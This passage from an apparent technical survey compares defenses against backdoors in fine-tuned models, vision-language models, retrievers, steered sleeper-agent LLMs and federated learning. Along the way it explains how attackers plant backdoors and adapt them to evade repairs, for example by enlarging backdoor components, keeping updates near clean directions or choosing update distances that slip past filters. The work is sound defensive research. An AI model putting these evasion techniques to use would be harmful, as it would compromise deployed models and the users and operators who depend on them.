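The results on classification are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% and an accuracy loss of less than 3%, but the attack still succeeded more than 10% of the time in 24 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The highest success rate was 33.1%, and accuracy fell by as much as 9.6 points. Ordinary classification errors explain some of the remaining attack successes. For example, one repaired model classified 92.5% of the two-class film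 reviews correctly. If its errors are spread evenly across the classes, it labels about 7.5% of negative reviews as positive without any trigger, compared with a measured attack success rate of 9.3%.

Once the prototypes exist, a repair takes five to ten minutes, compared with hundreds of minutes for methods that retrain each model. Applying the repair to clean models lowered their accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points on two datasets. An attacker who knows the defense can enlarge the backdoor's components in advance, so that more remains after the repair shrinks them. Enlarging them by half lowered accuracy to 48.3%, which an owner would notice. Enlarging them by 20% preserved accuracy, but the attacks succeeded only 8.6% and 11.1% of the time after the repair.

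Li and Kim's (2026) method needs no clean reference model, which would help an owner who does not know or trust the base model. ProtoPurify depends completely on the base model. It changes only the update, so it cannot remove a backdoor already in the base weights, such as one planted by poisoned pre-training documents.

### Directions that clean training would not use

The second method covers vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also studies the update but does not simulate any attacks. It compares the main directions of a backdoored update with those of a clean one. Most matched to within 30 degrees, but in all six attacks tested, one direction was more than 70 degrees away from anything in the clean update.

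Suppose clean fine-tuning changes a matrix mainly along directions A and B, and poisoned fine-tuning changes it mainly along A and C. The angles between the two sets are then 0 and 90 degrees, and C is the suspicious direction. Removing such directions reduced attack success to zero. Keeping only those directions of the update did not preserve the backdoor either, so the backdoor depends partly on what the model learned for its normal task.

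A defender does not have the clean update for comparison. Yang and colleagues found that a rough substitute is enough, because the main directions settle within the first few steps of training. Their method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes the base weights for eight steps on 64 clean samples. It takes the ten main directions of this short update and of the suspect one, and collects the suspect directions at an angle of more than 50 degrees as the columns of a matrix $D$. The repair is a single subtraction:

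$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,D D^\top .$$

The term $\Delta W\,DD^\top$ is the part of the update that lies along the directions in $D$. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models tested, when it captions photographs. TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks designed for vision-language models.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | OrthoPurify |
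|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 74.2% | 59.8% | 0% |
| Blended | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 86.0% | 51.8% | 0% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 96.3% | 52.3% | 81.6% | 26.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% | 83.6% | 17.0% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 44.8% | 50.6% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 0% |

OrthoPurify also reduced attack success to 0% in the other 18 settings, which covered a second model, Qwen3-VL, and a question-answering task. ANP and CLP, which prune overly sensitive neurons, left the success rate of every attack on Qwen3-VL above 93%. Each of the older defenses left at least 93% of the update's energy along the suspicious directions intact. This agrees with evidence from image classifiers that a backdoor can be spread across many neurons.

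The repair usually left captions as good as before, and sometimes improved them. Question answering got worse in a few settings, by at most 8.8 points. Most tests altered only the adapter, a small component that connects the image encoder to the language model, but the method also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all seven billion parameters. It lowered attack success from 96.9% to 6.8% for a backdoor in the image encoder alone.

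The perfect score calls for some caution because every main test used the same fixed phrase, "you have been hacked lol", as the attacker's output. The method does not require a fixed phrase, but the results do not show how it handles a backdoor whose output varies. An attacker can also train the update to stay close to the clean directions. Yang and colleagues countered this by lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees, and the attack again failed completely. When the update was pushed even closer, the backdoor itself stopped working. The defender would have to choose the lower threshold without knowing of the attack, and Yang and colleagues suggest always using the lowest one that keeps the model useful. Like ProtoPurify, OrthoPurify cannot remove a backdoor that is already in the base weights.

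### Repairs that left the backdoor in place

Systems built on language models contain other models that can carry a backdoor, such as the retriever that finds documents for an agent that answers questions by searching. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested standard repairs on a retriever that returns unhelpful passages when the question contains the trigger. This backdoor makes the search results worse but has no target class or fixed output. They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones.

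| Repair | Score on clean questions | Score on triggered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 passes | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| Pruning 30% of the weights, then fine-tuning, 20 passes | 54.2 | 25.5 |

Fine-tuning used 27,500 clean examples, far more than the reserve sets in most image experiments, and longer training did not consistently help. The pruning removed the smallest weights, a cruder criterion than any designed for backdoors, so its failure is weak evidence that better methods would also fail.

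Xu and colleagues also planted a second backdoor of their own and then unlearned it, hoping to remove the first one as well. The second backdoor worked every time before they unlearned it and never afterward, but the original remained. This is evidence against using a known backdoor as a stand-in for an unknown one, although the procedure came from image classification and may need more adaptation for retrievers.

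Steering takes less compute and leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They derived the direction from six questions Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. No single intervention disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a defender would need to know the trigger to compute it.

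In the same experiments, steering could damage a model's written answers without lowering its score on multiple-choice tests, so those scores are not enough to measure side effects. Image classifiers have less of this problem because their clean accuracy measures the task they were built for.

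## Why a federated server usually cannot run these defenses

In federated learning, clients keep their data on their own phones or computers, while a central server coordinates the training and ends up with the model. Any client can plant a backdoor through its own data, and the server has no data to search for poisoned samples.

### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the approach for private data such as the photos people take and everything they type on a phone, passwords included. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps, often for thousands of rounds:

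1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current model, called the global model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends back its new weights, or just the difference from the global model, called its update.
4. The server averages the results to get the next global model.

If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and returns the weights $w_k$, and the group has $n$ examples in all, the next global model is

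$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k .$$

A client that reports 300 examples counts three times as much as one that reports 100. The server cannot check these numbers, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) points out that a malicious client can lie about its dataset to gain influence.

A client can also tamper with the weights themselves. Suppose that $m$ clients count equally and the honest ones barely change the global model $w$. An attacker who wants the next global model to be $w^*$ can send

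$$w+m\,(w^*-w),$$

and the averaging cancels the factor $m$. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. In their tests, one attacker taking part in one round could give the global model a backdoor that worked every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, eight attackers achieved 50% success on the backdoor, while attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 clients.

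### Adding up updates without seeing them

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network that predicts the next word. Such networks usually have some weights that change only if a particular word occurs in the training text, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user has typed.

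The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, and secure aggregation reveals nothing else to it. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

Take three clients with the values 5, 7 and 9, who calculate modulo 100. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 83, and the second and third on 12. They send:

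- $5+40+83=128$, or 28 modulo 100;
- $7-40+12=-21$, or 79;
- $9-83-12=-86$, or 14.

The server computes $28+79+14=121$, which is 21 modulo 100, the sum of the original values. The three numbers it received look random. Real updates have millions of entries, and the clients mask each entry this way.

If a client loses its connection halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel out. The clients give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that enough of the remaining clients can reconstruct what is missing. A second mask protects a client whose update arrives late. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. With 1,024 clients and about a million weights, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. More recent work, such as *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated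 Learning* (2026), keeps individual updates secret even if the server colludes with a limited number of clients.

This privacy also protects attackers. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any parameters when nobody can see individual models, and that the server may not have validation data to test the result.

### What each family of defenses needs

| Family | What the defender needs | What a federated server has |
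|---|---|---|
| Sample detection, such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures | The suspect examples with their labels, and a network trained on them | Only the network |
| Most purification, such as Fine-Pruning, I-BAU and Feature Shift Tuning | The trained weights and a clean reserve set | The weights, and a reserve set only if it can collect one |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | The trained weights | The weights |

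Only sample detection strictly requires the training data. Anti-Backdoor Learning counts as sample detection here because it ranks individual training samples by their loss.

The server can run Channel Lipschitzness Pruning even with secure aggregation, since it still receives the global model. But the server would have to guess the threshold, and a bad guess can ruin the model, as happened to the WaNet network in tests by Iwahana and colleagues.

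A server could in principle purify a model with a reserve set of clean examples, but only if they resemble the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for cases where the clients' data differs from anything the server could easily get. People write differently in text messages than on Wikipedia, and their phone photos differ from those on Flickr. A company that could easily collect thousands of representative examples would have less reason to use federated learning.

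### The argument from data access

Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses they review can work in federated learning. Their argument has three premises:

1. The server sees only the clients' updates or, with secure aggregation, only the sum.
2. The defenses need to inspect either the training data or the models trained on them.
3. Inspecting a client's model can reveal its private data.

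The first premise is true by design. The second is clearly true of the detectors, which need a representation of every example, grouped by label. For the bird class of the running example, Spectral Signatures needs 5,250 vectors, one for each bird or marked plane. A client's update is a single vector that mixes the effects of all its examples, across classes. With secure aggregation, the server gets only one vector for the entire round. It could try to reconstruct the examples from an individual update, as some privacy attacks do, but federated learning is supposed to prevent that.

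The third premise is convincing for the clients' own models but not for the global model. The server already has the global model and sends it to them every round, so pruning or fine-tuning it reveals nothing new about the clients. The argument therefore rules out sample detection but not purification, which is difficult because the server must find clean data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also object that Neural Cleanse looks for pixel patterns in classifiers with few classes. Some of their own backdoors need no added pattern, such as one that makes the model classify cars with a racing stripe as birds. Others make a word predictor, which chooses among thousands of words, complete certain sentences with the attacker's word.

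### Why a test inside each client can fail

Each client has its own training examples, so it could run a detector on them and report or delete what it finds. But the detectors rely on poisoned samples being a minority of their class, which may not be true within one client's data.

Suppose a malicious client has 100 images labelled "bird", of which 80 are planes carrying the backdoor trigger. Even if Activation Clustering separated the two groups perfectly, its relative-size test would flag the smaller cluster, which contains the 20 real birds. Spectral Signatures would also delete the birds first. The class average lies four fifths of the way from the birds to the planes, so the birds are four times as far from it and their score, which is the squared distance, is 16 times as high.

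The reclassification test would probably fail too. If the test's network, trained without the suspect cluster, had only this client's data, its only examples of "bird" would be planes with the mark. It would then tend to put the real birds in some other class, and the test would flag them as poisoned.

If 100 clients each had 100 bird images, those 80 marked planes would be only 0.8% of the total. The usual assumption would then hold for the clients' combined data, but nobody can see all of it.

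A malicious client can also skip the test, report a false result or tamper with its weights afterwards. Testing inside clients is therefore most useful when the attacker controls some of a client's data but not its software, such as when a hospital has unknowingly collected poisoned images.

### Honest clients that look suspicious, and repairs that wear off

Many federated defenses compare clients' updates instead of training samples. Krum, for example, uses the update closest to its nearest neighbours. But honest clients' updates also differ because their data differ, such as when one person photographs seabirds and another photographs trucks.

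*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) presents backdoors that exploit this. Their triggers are unusual but genuine inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels "truck". The backdoors worked when 0.5 to 1% of the clients were malicious, and they got past Krum and limits on the size of updates. Attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest clients with diverse data.

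Federated models also often keep learning from their users for as long as they are in service, so an attacker can try again after a repair. If 1% of clients are malicious and each round uses 100 clients, at least one attacker takes part in 63% of rounds. Min and colleagues found that briefly retraining repaired classifiers with a few poisoned pictures revived their backdoors. Continued federated training could do the same to a repaired global model.

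A defense that runs in every round can also fail slowly, because a little poison gets through each time. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) calls this backdoor leakage. In a test on handwritten characters, 3% of the clients in each round were malicious. The defenses blocked much of the poison in any one round, but over 12,000 rounds the attack success rate approached 100% for every existing defense tested.

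### Keeping a small clean set on the server

FLTrust gives the server a few examples of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the service provider collect a clean "root dataset", which can contain fewer than 100 examples. In each round the server trains on it just as a client would and obtains its own update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ then receives a trust score based on the angle between the two:

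$$T_i=\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big).$$

The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i .$$

An update at 60 degrees to the server's update has a trust score of 0.5, and one at more than 90 degrees has no influence. The rescaling also stops the simple form of model replacement, because it reverses the effect of an attacker multiplying an update by 100.

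On handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. Ordinary training had the same error rate with no attack. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. But these attacks are meant to make the model less accurate overall, and a low error rate does not rule out a backdoor.

FLTrust did badly against backdoors in a later test in *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a competing method. On CIFAR-10, the attacks still succeeded 68.4% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 81.7% without a defense to 65.2%. One likely reason is that a malicious client also trains on the normal task, so its update can point in much the same direction as the server's.

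FLTrust works well only if the root dataset is not too different from the clients' data. The server also has to compare each client's update with its own, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

*Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the first requirement. The server typically has 50 pictures, which it alters slightly so that models misclassify them. Backdoored models tend to put the altered pictures in the target class with unusually high confidence. The server divides the clients' models into two groups, uses the group that shows less of this behaviour, and keeps a record of each client's trustworthiness from round to round. The pictures need not come from the task the model is trained for. For example, pictures from CIFAR-10 could be used to protect a traffic-sign model. The method's clean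 accuracy was at most 5% below the best result.

Many other defenses treat the larger group of updates as benign. Ali and colleagues object that attackers can be a majority in one round even if they are a minority of all clients. If 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in roughly one round in five.

### Asking clients which neurons to prune

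Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, so it needs clean inputs to find them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, have the clients do this part after training:

1. Each client runs its own data through the global model and ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation.
2. The server averages the rankings and prunes the least active neurons first.
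3. It stops when accuracy on a small validation set falls too far. If it has no such set, it asks the clients to measure accuracy on their own data.

Malicious clients can submit false rankings to protect their backdoor, but each false ranking has a limited effect. Suppose a layer's 512 neurons are ranked from most active (1) to least active (512), and nine honest clients give the backdoor neuron rank 500. If a tenth client gives it rank 1, the average is still about 450. In a second version, each client only votes to keep or remove each neuron, so one false vote cannot overturn a clear majority.

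Pruning alone removed a backdoor that made the network classify a 9 as a 1, but not one that made it classify a 9 as a 5, because the second backdoor used the same neurons as the normal task. Wu and colleagues therefore also limit extreme weights. They argue that a backdoor needs unusually large values to outweigh all the features that support the correct answer. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning is based on a similar idea.

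On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the full method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9%, but accuracy fell by 5.5%. Adding a round of federated fine-tuning reduced the drop in accuracy to 1.7%, but attack success was then 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, where several attackers each planted part of the trigger, average attack success fell by more than 70% and accuracy by less than 2%.

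The method relies on an honest majority, but it works better with secure aggregation than FLTrust does. The server needs only the average ranking, so clients could send their rankings through the same masked sum as their updates. The server then couldn't check that each client had sent a valid ranking.

### Inspecting models inside protected hardware

Bagdasaryan and colleagues worry that anyone who inspects a client's model may learn about the client's data. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with trusted execution environments, areas of a processor sealed off from the rest of the computer. Other machines can verify which program runs inside, but even the computer's owner cannot read the program's memory.

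In each round, CrowdGuard sends the clients' models to protected areas on other clients' machines. A program there runs each model on the local client's data, measures how the hidden layers behave and reports which models look poisoned. The server, which has its own protected area, groups these reports to limit the influence of false ones and leaves out the rejected models. Nobody sees another client's model, and each client's data stay on its own machine.

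CrowdGuard correctly identified every poisoned and clean model in a wide range of tests, including some where the clients had very different data. It also withstood attackers who knew about it. A client took 29.5 seconds on average to check 20 models.

CrowdGuard requires every participant to have the special hardware. This is reasonable for a group of hospitals, the kind of setting Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind, but less so for millions of phones. It also assumes that fewer than half of the clients in each round are malicious, which random selection does not guarantee if many clients are malicious overall.

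### Applying SPECTRE to clients instead of samples

The paper that measured backdoor leakage also proposes a defense called shadow learning. It uses SPECTRE, which estimates how clean representations vary and removes outliers, but applies it to clients rather than individual samples. Each client averages the representations of its samples with the target label and sends this average to the server, which checks for unusual averages.

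This helps with the client whose 80 marked planes outnumbered its 20 birds. If planes and birds lie four standard deviations apart, roughly as in one of the attacks by Tran and colleagues, the client's average lies 3.2 standard deviations from that of a clean client. An average of 100 samples normally varies by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the client stands out unless honest clients differ from each other by a similar amount. But an attacker with 80 clients could put one marked plane in each, which would move each average by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to notice.

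The filter will miss some malicious clients, so Wang and colleagues train a backbone model with all clients and accept that it may have the backdoor. They also train a shadow model with only the clients that pass the filter, and they stop its training early. The system uses the backbone's label for a picture unless that label is the target class, "bird", in which case it uses the shadow model's label. When the data change, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch, so leaked poison does not build up over thousands of rounds.

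Early stopping works only if the model learns the normal task before the backdoor, the opposite of what Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on. Which it learns first depends on the amount of poison. With 3% of clients malicious, the model reached 99% accuracy on the normal task before the attack's success rate exceeded 1%. With 25% malicious, it learned the backdoor first. The filter therefore has to reduce the share of malicious clients enough for early stopping to work.

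On the handwritten characters, shadow learning reduced attack success by 95 to 99%, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. The method needs an upper bound on the share of malicious clients. It also needs either the target class or a list of candidate classes, with a separate shadow model for each candidate. It assumes that malicious clients poison only their data and otherwise follow the protocol, including when they compute their averages. The main version requires the server to see individual updates, though Wang and colleagues say it could be adapted to secure aggregation.

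### Unlearning samples that the server has never seen

SCRUB-FL, by Wehbi and colleagues, runs Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering inside each client. The client uses the flagged pictures to train a small generator, a network that produces similar pictures, rather than deleting them. It sends the generator's weights to the server along with its update, and the server averages the generators. After training, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 artificial suspicious pictures. It then trains the global model to give every class the same probability on these pictures while still classifying clean ones correctly.

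The table gives averages over three kinds of attack, with 20 to 40 of the 100 clients malicious. The FLAME defense groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 81.7% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| FLAME | 57.0% | 67.9% | 65.2% | 47.2% |
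| FLTrust | 65.2% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.7% | 8.7% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.0% | 12.7% | 37.3% | 8.6% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9% | 4.0% | 91.2% | 3.9% |

The results are good, but it is unclear why the method works. Activation Clustering always flags the smaller cluster here, and the attackers poison 30% of their local data. A client with 500 CIFAR-10 pictures would have 150 marked planes labelled "bird" and, if its classes are balanced, only about 50 real birds, so Activation Clustering would flag the real birds. The spectral test flags samples more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. If the two groups are compact, the planes lie about 0.6 standard deviations from the average and the birds about 1.7, so it would also miss the planes. Clients' classes were far from balanced in the experiments, so the tests may have worked on clients with many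 real birds.

Alternatively, the repair may depend little on what the clients flag. When Wehbi and colleagues left out one of the two detectors, attack success stayed below 10% in every case. They did not leave out both, or try plain fine-tuning on the server's clean pictures alone. The server has 500 of these, taken from the test set, so the method does need a reserve set. Like shadow learning, it also assumes that attackers follow the protocol, but a client could ignore the protocol and train its generator on anything.

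The table also shows that older purification methods can reduce accuracy in federated training. Fine-Pruning removed most of the backdoor but more than halved accuracy on traffic signs. Wehbi and colleagues attribute this loss to neurons that serve both the backdoor and the normal task. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), another federated defense, reports that pruning works worse in federated training than in centralized training.

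Fine-tuning can have similar problems. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tried a centralized repair that starts fine-tuning at a very high learning rate. It often destroyed the weights of federated models until they limited the size of the gradients. They could not tell whether federated models are fundamentally different or the method is very sensitive to its settings.

### Why one type of defense leaves a gap

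Fenaux and colleagues also argue that no single type of defense can be enough. They measure an attack by $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Defenses that filter updates or limit their influence work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates are then easy to recognise. A small $\delta$ suits defenses that repair the global model, because fine-tuning can remove a weak backdoor before doing much damage to the normal task.

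An attacker who knows the defense can choose $\delta$ to evade it. If a filter catches everything beyond a distance of 5, the attacker stays at 4. If a repair such as fine-tuning removes everything closer than 3, the attacker goes beyond 3. Using both defenses leaves only the range from 3 to 5, which a stronger repair or a stricter filter could close. Combining two filters or two repairs doesn't help in the same way, because filters all miss small distances and repairs all miss large ones.

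The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and an attacker who sees all the honest updates before sending any malicious ones. The repair method was the paper's modified fine-tuning, using 2,000 clean images. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed.

| Defense during aggregation | Used alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Metrics (filters by several distances) | 4 | more than 8 |
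| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 |
| Limit on the size of updates | 1 | 4 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client. Combining it with another defense helped by widely varying amounts, and it did not improve the median of group averages at all. The three best combinations still left attack success at 13.7% for FLAME, 26.9% for Krum and 35.5% for Multi-Metrics. Fenaux and colleagues count these as successful defenses because they set the limit for attack success at 50%. Accuracy was between 74.9% and 79.6%, compared with about 84.6% without a defense.

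The theory also simplifies the problem by using $\delta$, which measures only how far a malicious update is from the honest average. Two updates at the same distance can point in different directions, and fine-tuning may remove one more easily than the other. Fenaux and colleagues aimed their attacks at the filter and argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter and fine-tuning combined. An attacker who also looked for a direction that resists fine-tuning might do better.

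The three best combinations need individual client updates, so they cannot run under ordinary secure aggregation. They also need a reserve set of 2,000 images, which is 4% of the training data and nearly as many as the average client has.
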